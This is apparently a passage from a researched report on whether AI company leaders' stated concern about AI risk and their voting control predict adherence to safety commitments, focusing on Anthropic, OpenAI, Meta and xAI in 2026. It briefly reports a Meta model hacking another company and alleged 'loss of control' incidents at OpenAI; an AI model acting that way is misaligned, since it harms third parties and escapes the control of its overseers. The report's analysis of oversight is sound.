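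Studies that measure chief executives' power but not their values have found a less hopeful pattern. *How do powerful CEOs view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?* (2013) reports that beyond a certain threshold, more powerful chief executives significantly reduce investment in CSR. *CEO power and CSR*, which covers American public companies from 2000 to 2018, also finds less CSR under powerful chief executives, especially those who are young or overconfident. Chin and colleagues could still be right, because if most chief executives regard CSR as a cost, giving them more power will reduce it on average, even if the few who care about it use their power to do more. But the pattern is a reason to be wary of removing checks on a leader just because that leader currently has good intentions.

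Findings differ on whether chief executives' politics are related to CSR. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) examined 751 American chief executives and found that companies led by more liberal ones had more CSR and less irresponsibility. The meta-analysis by Ozgen and colleagues found the same two relationships, but some individual studies have found no effect on CSR. Heubeck (2025), in *Sustainable by Ideology*, notes that researchers have barely explored how chief executives' politics relate to ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance.

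A company's conduct may instead reflect its employees' beliefs. *Red, blue, and purple firms* measured the politics of employees at Fortune 500 companies by their political contributions, and found that employees' politics predict advances in corporate social responsibility. The relationship was stronger in companies that rely heavily on skilled people and whose chief executive had been there a long time. AI developers rely heavily on skilled people, and several are still run by a founder. Their researchers are hard to replace, so a company may keep a safety commitment because its staff would leave if it didn't.

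### Good conduct before bad

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterwards. Ormiston and Wong (2013) applied the idea to companies and found, as they had predicted, that a company's good works were followed by more irresponsible treatment of the people it affects. Wong called the result "very counterintuitive" in a university announcement by Nealon.

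The pattern was stronger under chief executives who cared about being seen as moral. In My Startup World's *New Research Predicts CEOs Most Likely to Engage in Unethical Behaviour*, Ormiston gives the example of Kenneth Lay of Enron, who endowed university chairs and gave large sums to charity before the company's fraud came to light. A single case is weak evidence, and many generous executives never commit fraud.

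Licensing is also only one possible explanation of the pattern. Large, prominent companies may do more good works and also attract more scrutiny, which brings more of their misconduct to light. A company that expects trouble might start giving to charity to protect its reputation. Ozgen and colleagues found a moderate positive relationship between responsibility and irresponsibility across companies, which is consistent with all three explanations. *Moral Licensing Versus Consistency* contrasts licensing with an opposing psychological tendency, in which people who have acted well may come to think of themselves as good and try to live up to it.

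These two tendencies lead to opposite expectations about AI leaders. A leader who has warned about AI for years should find it embarrassing to break a safety promise if consistency is the stronger tendency. If licensing is stronger, the same record might make a breach feel excusable, because the leader is confident of being one of the responsible people. A fair test would have to compare a company's breaches with the number of commitments it had made.

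Reputation could also make other people more forgiving. Anthropic's score in the AI Safety Index barely changed after it withdrew its pause pledge. Its framework had other merits, but a company with a worse reputation might have been judged more harshly for the same rollback.

### Applying the research to AI developers

Apart from the Danish hospital study, most of these samples consist of large, publicly traded American companies. Binding law governs much of the conduct in the fraud studies. An executive who falsifies accounts risks prison, and auditors and regulators are paid to look for it, whereas a leader who dropped a voluntary safety commitment in 2024 mostly risked criticism. Weaker enforcement allows both a leader's values and competitive pressure to influence decisions more, so the research on fraud can't show which will have the greater effect.

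Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is a better comparison because it is voluntary, but CSR ratings record the good things a company does and rarely track whether it kept its promises.

Averages over hundreds of companies are also weak evidence about any one person. A CEO effect of 15 percent means that differences between chief executives are associated with 15 percent of the variation in performance across a large group of companies, not that Altman determines 15 percent of what OpenAI does. Most of the companies in that group operate in calmer industries, and few have founders with special voting shares.

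The findings on overconfidence may apply more directly to AI developers than the other misconduct findings, because overconfidence doesn't depend on bad intentions. A leader who expects safeguards to improve quickly can sincerely promise to have them ready before models become dangerous. If the models improve faster than the safeguards, the company has to delay a release, breach the commitment or rewrite it. Companies can revise their published safety frameworks more easily than executives can revise profits they have overstated, so companies may roll back overoptimistic safety commitments more often than they breach them.

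## Stated concern about AI risk as a predictor

Chin and colleagues could infer chief executives' politics from donations they made before taking the job. AI leaders have left no comparably clear record of how concerned they are about AI risk. Anyone testing whether concern predicts conduct has to estimate it from petitions, interviews and testimony, and the result depends heavily on which of these sources they use.

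### Coding what leaders say

Signatures on public statements are the easiest evidence to code, because a leader either signed or didn't. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

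Probability estimates of AI risk are hard to compare. Musk said in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI going bad. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Musk's estimate has no time frame and could include outcomes far milder than extinction.

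Testimony and positions on legislation are probably better evidence. Lawmakers can hold a witness to an earlier answer, and a law that a leader supports would bind their own company. Most of the statements below come from an evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its index.

| Leader | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Other dated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
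| Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | July 2023: warned senators that AI could enable bioweapons within two to three years. 2025: said misuse and AI autonomy could threaten millions of lives. September 2026: called for slower progress. |
| Musk | Signed | Did not sign | 2014: called AI the biggest existential threat. September 2023: told senators the chance that AI kills everyone is above zero. 2024: gave the 10 to 20 percent estimate. September 2026: endorsed Amodei's essay. |
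| Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | October 2023: said the world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change. 2025: compared AI to nuclear energy. July 2026: proposed a standards body to test frontier models. |
| Altman | Did not sign | Signed | 2015: said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. 2023: urged senators to require licences and outside audits. May 2025: called a government approval requirement "disastrous". September 2026: agreed on slowing down. |
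| Zuckerberg | Did not sign | Did not sign | 2017: called doomsday talk irresponsible. 2024: described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk. |

The two signature columns lead to opposite conclusions about whether stated concern predicts safety. Of the five companies, the three whose leaders signed the extinction statement had the best grades in July 2026. But Musk, the only one of the five leaders to sign the pause letter, which asked for much more, ran the company with the lowest grade.

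Musk did not sign the extinction statement, but that can hardly mean he was unconcerned. Two of xAI's other co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, did sign it. The match between signatures and grades may also be luck, since three of the five companies picked at random would be the three with the highest grades one time in ten.

Altman is difficult to code because his position has changed so much. In 2023 he wanted the federal government to license AI developers. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership in AI, and he predicted in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require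 frontier developers to bring in outside evaluators.

Altman may have changed his mind as the technology changed. But OpenAI's interests changed too. A licensing system is less of a threat to a company with a clear lead, as OpenAI had in early 2023, than to one whose rivals are catching up. In either case, a study that rated Altman's stated concern about AI risk in 2023 would have scored it much higher than a study in mid-2025 would have.

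### Cheap and costly statements

A leader who isn't concerned about AI risk would lose little by signing a sentence about extinction, so a signature is weak evidence of concern. A statement is stronger evidence if making it means giving up money, time or freedom of action, because a leader who doesn't believe it then has a reason to keep quiet.

Leaders can even call for a pause without ever having to act on it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these offers would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

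Altman made a statement with a higher financial cost that September, when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Companies postpone share offerings for many reasons, however, and outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced this decision. Anthropic more clearly gave up money when it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. That dispute concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle than that it will do so to prevent an AI catastrophe.

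Warning about AI risk can also benefit the companies that do it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their talk was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

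Leaders may also understate their concern about AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible and express more fear in private. If some leaders exaggerate their concern and others understate it, ranking them by their public statements could give a considerably different order from ranking them by their beliefs.

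In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments.

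This finding bears only indirectly on stated concern, because reassuring people about AI risk is different from warning them about it. A leader can do both in the same interview, saying that AI might kill everyone and that their own company has the risk under control. The three companies also ranked second, third and seventh out of nine, so a gap between what a company says and what it does doesn't identify the worst performers.

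### A rank test

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks.

Ranking the leaders by concern is a matter of judgement, but a defensible order, from most to least concerned, is Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Altman, Zuckerberg. This is based on their statements up to June 2026, when the index stopped collecting evidence. Amodei has warned most consistently. Musk has the longest record of concern and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. Hassabis has been steady but milder, and Altman softened his tone in 2025.

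| Leader | Concern rank | Company's rank in July 2026 (score) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 1 | 1 (2.66) | 0 |
| Musk | 2 | 5 (0.65) | 9 |
| Hassabis | 3 | 3 (2.01) | 0 |
| Altman | 4 | 2 (2.28) | 4 |
| Zuckerberg | 5 | 4 (1.32) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30, a weak positive relationship. Ranking Musk first would also be reasonable, since he is the only one of the five leaders who signed the pause letter, and it would change the correlation to −0.10. Leaving him out raises it to 0.80. The case for concern as a predictor therefore depends almost entirely on how Musk is ranked and whether he is included, and it would be wrong to exclude him just because he doesn't fit the pattern.

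None of these results can be distinguished from chance. Five leaders can be ranked in 120 orders. In a two-sided test, which counts strong agreement and strong disagreement alike, two of those orders are perfect, so a perfect correlation would occur by chance 1.7 percent of the time. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ordering lowers the correlation to 0.90, and ten of the 120 orders give a correlation at least that far from zero. That is 8.3 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold, so with five leaders only a perfect ordering is statistically significant. A correlation at least as far from zero as 0.30 would occur by chance about two times in three. With four leaders, even a perfect ordering is not significant, and a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.80 would occur by chance a third of the time.

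The correlation also depends on which grades are used. The same ordering of leaders gives 0.60 on the December 2025 grades, because xAI then ranked just above Meta. Without Musk, the correlation for the four remaining leaders is 0.40 on the White House scores, where OpenAI came first. Leaving out the two index domains that give credit for talking about extreme risk makes no difference.

Z.ai is a sixth case. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025, which none of the other five leaders has done. Yet by July 2026 Z.ai had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. It got an F in three of the index's six domains, including existential safety, and the Future of Life Institute attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's leadership.

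Zhang signed a call for governments to ban superintelligence, which did not oblige Z.ai to do anything in the meantime. Ranking him as the most concerned of the six leaders gives a correlation of −0.14, but that placement is open to challenge because his public record is much thinner than Amodei's or Musk's. Still, publishing a framework is a far smaller step for a company than giving up superintelligence, and Z.ai had not published one even though Zhang was willing to call for the ban.

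### The endorsements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. According to Berkowitz, Musk quoted the essay an hour later and wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed within two and a half hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the essay's direction correct that evening, but Zuckerberg did not join them.

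The leaders used similar words but made different promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman called this a great idea and also made a safety commitment, writing that "we will do the same".

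Musk proposed that AI companies test one another's models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers as participants. LBC noted that he did not explicitly commit xAI to hosting evaluators. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through". In July he had suggested a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Neither man promised specific action by his company, so neither company could break a promise made that day.

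On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, a much weaker promise than giving them the access an employee has.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings,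 but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, asks companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control, and this arrangement falls short of that. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish and that Anthropic had become more open as talks went on, so its good terms were partly the result of bargaining.

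OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

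OpenAI announced four embedded assessments on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another evaluation group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended in September that assessments be continuous, which a six-week review is not, and that they produce detailed reports at least every quarter.

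The restrictions on staff contact attracted the most criticism. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

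Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge, though they plausibly satisfy the White House accord. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. He had just lost his job there, so he is not a neutral witness, but the published terms support him on the main point. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

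METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and a defined assignment at OpenAI, so the choice of evaluator can't explain the difference between the two companies. However, Altman set no deadline, and OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so it is fairer to call his commitment unfulfilled as of December 2026 than breached.

Google, Meta and xAI are harder to judge because press coverage concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI, and a lack of news about the other three is not evidence that they did nothing. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a Google DeepMind pilot that tests models on proprietary benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments. The pilot predates Amodei's essay, and testing a model in a secure environment is different from letting outsiders work inside the company.

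### When leaders agree

Stated concern can predict differences in conduct only if it differs between leaders. After 12 September, a researcher scoring leaders by their latest statements would have to give Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis nearly the same score, and Zuckerberg a lower one. Those scores might still help explain Meta's conduct, but they couldn't explain why Anthropic gave METR more access than OpenAI did, because Amodei and Altman had promised the same thing on the same day.

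Circumstances may account for much of that difference. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Amodei had time to work out his proposal before publishing it. Altman matched it within hours, though he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. OpenAI also had more reason to worry about what outsiders might find. California sued the company in the week of its announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company expecting lawsuits has a motive to keep its internal messages private, whoever leads it.

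A leader's longer record may still be of some use for prediction. Amodei had warned about AI steadily for years, whereas Altman had reversed himself on regulation, and a September forecast favoring the more consistent leader would have proved correct by December. But nobody appears to have published that forecast in advance, and many other differences between the companies would have supported the same prediction. A fairer test will come around March 2027, when Apollo's four months at OpenAI are due to end and OpenAI will have to widen its assessors' access, keep the present limits or let the arrangement lapse.

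## Public dismissal of AI risk: Zuckerberg and Meta

Three days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Zuckerberg rejected the idea of a coordinated slowdown. He wrote on X that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). If a leader's dismissal of AI risk predicts broken safety commitments, Meta is the most likely of the five companies to show it.

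### What counts as dismissal

Leaders count as dismissing AI risk only if they play it down in public. Silence doesn't qualify, and neither does low private concern, which outsiders can't observe. For example, Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is weak evidence of his views.

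Dismissal is harder to separate from the view that AI is safer when everyone can use it, which often leads people to favour publishing model weights. Zuckerberg defended this view in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, a single person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, defenders would use them to find and fix weaknesses.

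The argument works best where defenders benefit from a tool as much as attackers do. Software companies can often patch a flaw within days, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, writing that biological risk calls for extra humility because there are few precedents. A company also can't take back weights it has published. These objections are serious, but someone who accepts the argument may still take AI risk seriously, so accepting it does not by itself amount to dismissing the risk.

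### What Zuckerberg and LeCun have said

In 2017, Zuckerberg dismissed doomsday talk about AI as "pretty irresponsible." By 2024 he was more selective. In a podcast interview quoted by the Future of Life Institute, he said it made sense to worry about bioweapons, but that Meta focused more on risks it could already see than on theoretical ones such as deception by AI. He was more worried about an untrustworthy government or company having the most powerful AI.

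That July he published a letter calling open-source AI the world's best shot at economic opportunity and security for everyone, according to Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story*. In his 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence", he argued that AI should help people pursue their own goals instead of automating away their jobs, according to Madhyamam's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI ‘personal superintelligence’*. Both are mainly about who should benefit from AI, so they are weak evidence that he dismissed AI risk.

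The August 2026 essay is more mixed. Zuckerberg wrote that he was surprised by the amount of "doom" in the way AI developers talk. He also argued that developers could not align a single superintelligence with everyone, because people's values conflict. Yet he listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta was working on. He came closest to saying that AI risk is not worth slowing down for in a claim quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), that any policy delaying American model releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership.

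Platformer objected that the essay redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though recent incidents had shown that controlling AI systems was already a practical problem. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared.

In September Zuckerberg accepted that a lab should slow down when safety requires it, but he did not accept that labs should slow down together. He also agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that safety is more an engineering matter than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had dismissed the danger of AI in 2017, but by 2026 he was mostly dismissing the need for governments or rivals to set Meta's pace.

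Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left around the end of 2025, more bluntly called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." He said researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worried about superintelligence. Zuckerberg can't use that argument, because he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. Their reasons for playing down the danger are nearly opposite, so a yes-or-no score for dismissal would hide the difference.

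### How dismissal could affect adherence

A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated may make fewer safety promises. Safety staff may have less authority, because the chief executive might not support them when they want to delay a release. Researchers who care about safety may prefer to work elsewhere, leaving the company with too few people to run the tests it has promised.

Weak authority and weak hiring should lead to more breaches, but making fewer promises should reduce the number. Suppose one company makes twenty promises and breaks four, while another makes five and breaks two. The first has twice as many breaches but keeps 80 percent of its promises, while the second keeps only 60 percent. A dismissive leader's company could therefore have fewer breaches yet keep a smaller share of its promises.

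There is little sign that Meta has been unable to hire safety researchers. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) describes Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI as a way to hire Alexandr Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Labs. But hiring safety researchers doesn't guarantee that they can stop a release.

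The evidence on who has authority over Meta's releases is less reassuring. Under Meta's current safety framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release, and the director works under the Chief AI Officer. The Future of Life Institute also found that Meta undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In August, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. That could be a real check on management, although he still has a majority of shareholder votes.

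### Meta's two safety frameworks

Meta kept the main promise it had made at Seoul by publishing its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit (Meta, 2025). The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of human control over AI. Meta said it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". Zuckerberg had described AI deception in similar terms the year before. The omission of loss of control is the best evidence that his views limited what Meta promised.

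The replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out in April 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Trigger for the "critical" level | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | The same, or further development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario |
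| Promise at that level | Stop development until Meta finds adequate mitigations | Continue development only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Who approves releases | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reporting | Continue sharing model cards and research papers | Publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, and a description of intended model behaviour |

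The Center for AI Policy had criticised the first framework for covering only misuse and for the vague term "uniquely enable". A model arguably doesn't uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model could help just as much, so the threshold might have become harder to reach as the industry advanced. Meta's new trigger partly fixes this.

The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the four companies that weakened their pause pledges, and Meta did change the heading "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta must still stop if its safeguards don't work. Withdrawing a clear promise to stop is a rollback, but Meta also added promises on almost everything else.

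Some of the new promises are also specific enough for outsiders to check. As an example of its standard for biological risk, Meta says a model should respond safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test of hazardous requests, and at least 40 percent of the time when the tester uses typical methods of getting around safeguards. This standard is lenient, since a model could fail 60 percent of the time under attack and still pass.

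The framework opens with almost the same sentences about personal superintelligence as Zuckerberg's 2025 memo, so his ideas clearly reached the people who wrote it. Yet it also covers loss of control, which he had not treated as urgent two years earlier. LeCun's departure may have made it easier to include, but Meta had also put Wang in charge of its AI work, and its models had become more capable.

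### Whether Meta has kept its promises

Meta's reporting has been reasonably good, if not always prompt. It released its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 and summarised its safety findings that day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026). The preparedness report (Meta, 2026) is dated 28 April, though that may be the date of a revision. The framework only requires a report "in a timely manner", so a twenty-day gap is probably not a breach. Meta (2026) produced another report in June for a version of the model called Muse Spark Contemplating.

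Muse Spark 1.1 was a more demanding case. In its July report, Meta (2026) found that the model reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, as its framework requires. However, Meta judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to establish a way of auditing the framework.

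Muse Wonder, released in October, is a less clear case. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was high-risk for chemical and biological misuse. It published a model card and promised a full report "soon", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). The card covers all three of the framework's risk areas, so Meta could argue it had already done enough. But the framework requires considerable detail about tests and decisions, and if the card lacks it, a full report published many months later would be hard to call timely.

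The hacking incident in August tests another promise. Meta says it will promptly update a model's preparedness report if events, such as a major incident, materially change its risk assessment. Not updating the report then would break the promise, but Meta decides whether an incident is major and whether its assessment has changed.

Meta's most surprising decision was to delay Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months. Zuckerberg said the delay was for work on safety and security, but companies delay products for many reasons. Meta also doesn't appear to have promised the delay, so it is better evidence that Meta will postpone a launch for safety than that it keeps its commitments. The extra work did not catch every flaw. Within weeks of the September launch, an outside researcher found one that could have exposed users' emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters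 Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, so at least that safeguard worked.

A leader can delay a product like Muse without fearing catastrophe. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports Zuckerberg's argument that users will avoid agents that don't follow their instructions and that companies are liable for harm. Those incentives are strong when an agent might leak a customer's emails, but weaker for a catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year and would mostly hurt people who aren't Meta's customers. Concern about AI risk should matter most for commitments about catastrophic harm, and the Muse delay is little evidence of whether Meta would keep them.

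### Fewer promises or more breaches?

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The refusal broke no commitment, but together with Meta's narrow first framework, it suggests that in 2025 Zuckerberg's dismissal of AI risk was a better predictor of how much Meta would promise than of whether it would keep its promises.

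Even that pattern weakened in 2026, when Meta promised much more under the same chief executive. The wider framework probably helped raise its index grade from D to D+. Meta's record contains no clear breach of its frontier safety commitments, and its one clear rollback resembles those of three companies whose leaders say they are worried about AI risk. This does not show that dismissing AI risk is harmless, because Meta's promises have so far required little that conflicted with its plans.

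Mistral looks like a better example than Meta of dismissal leading to a breach, but its leaders' views are not an obvious explanation for the breach. The index's reviewers, who ranked Mistral last, said its leaders downplay frontier risk, and it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul when METR counted in December 2025. Seven other signatories had not published theirs either, including Z.ai, whose chief executive had called for a ban on superintelligence. Meta published on time despite Zuckerberg's views.

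Zuckerberg's stance may affect other companies' promises more than Meta's. Some rivals have pledged to pause only under conditions that depend on what competitors do, so a frontier company that won't join a slowdown gives them a reason not to pause. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, calls Zuckerberg an "AI accelerationist" and notes that coordination fails if one party doesn't comply, though she also questions whether a slowdown was ever realistic. If she is right about coordination, his position would damage the records of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI on keeping safety commitments, but not Meta's.

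## Founder voting control and one-person policy reversals

Zuckerberg changed Meta's AI policies several times between 2024 and 2026, and the other shareholders could not have outvoted him at any point. His majority comes from Meta's dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Alphabet also have dual-class shares. Musk personally holds enough votes to control SpaceX, while Hassabis works for Alphabet, which two other people can control.

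### How a minority owner gets a majority of the votes

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 150 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 850 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder then has 1,500 votes against the public's 850, or 64 percent of the total, while owning 15 percent of the company. The founder would still have a majority with only 91 Class B shares, which would carry 910 votes against 909 for the public's 909 shares. At ten votes a share, someone who holds all the Class B shares needs only about 9.1 percent of the company for a majority.

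According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg held 99.8 percent of the company's Class B shares and 60.8 percent of all votes on 1 April 2026, though he owned only about 13.5 percent of all shares. When he sells Class B shares, they become ordinary shares with fewer votes, so he could sell almost a third of his holding before losing his majority.

Zuckerberg's share of the vote is even larger at an actual meeting, because some ordinary shareholders don't take part. Attendance figures from Meta (2026) imply that he held about 66 percent of the votes present in May 2026. The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on the ballot, including one about the dual-class structure, and Zuckerberg could have defeated any of them on his own. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to back a proposal that Meta publish results separately for each class of share, which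 would show more clearly how other shareholders voted.

### What control of the votes decides

Shareholders elect and remove directors and approve some large changes, such as mergers, but management, which answers to the board, normally decides whether an AI model is ready for release. A controlling shareholder outside management who objected to a release might have to replace the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Musk and Zuckerberg don't need to do this because they are chief executives themselves. Their votes matter mainly because they prevent anyone from dismissing them over an unpopular decision.

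Musk has the stronger protection. Class B shareholders elect 51 percent of SpaceX's directors, rounded up to five of the eight, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk holds 91.6 percent of the Class B shares. He also has 82.3 percent of all votes, counting the extra shares the underwriters had bought by the time the public offering was completed (SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX considers five of its directors independent, but Musk can replace all five.

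SpaceX's charter also allows only a majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, said in Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* that such a provision is uncommon. Boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, also objected that Class B shareholders will elect 51 percent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026), so Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board.

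SpaceX shareholders other than Musk have little power to put a proposal to a vote. To submit one, they must have held either $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company for six months, and they must solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. A shareholder who wanted SpaceX to publish safety reports would therefore have to solicit Musk, since everyone else combined has less than 18 percent of the votes.

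Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have 27.4 and 25.3 percent of the votes, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), so they have a majority only when they vote together. Sundar Pichai, the CEO, has less than 1 percent.

| Leader | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
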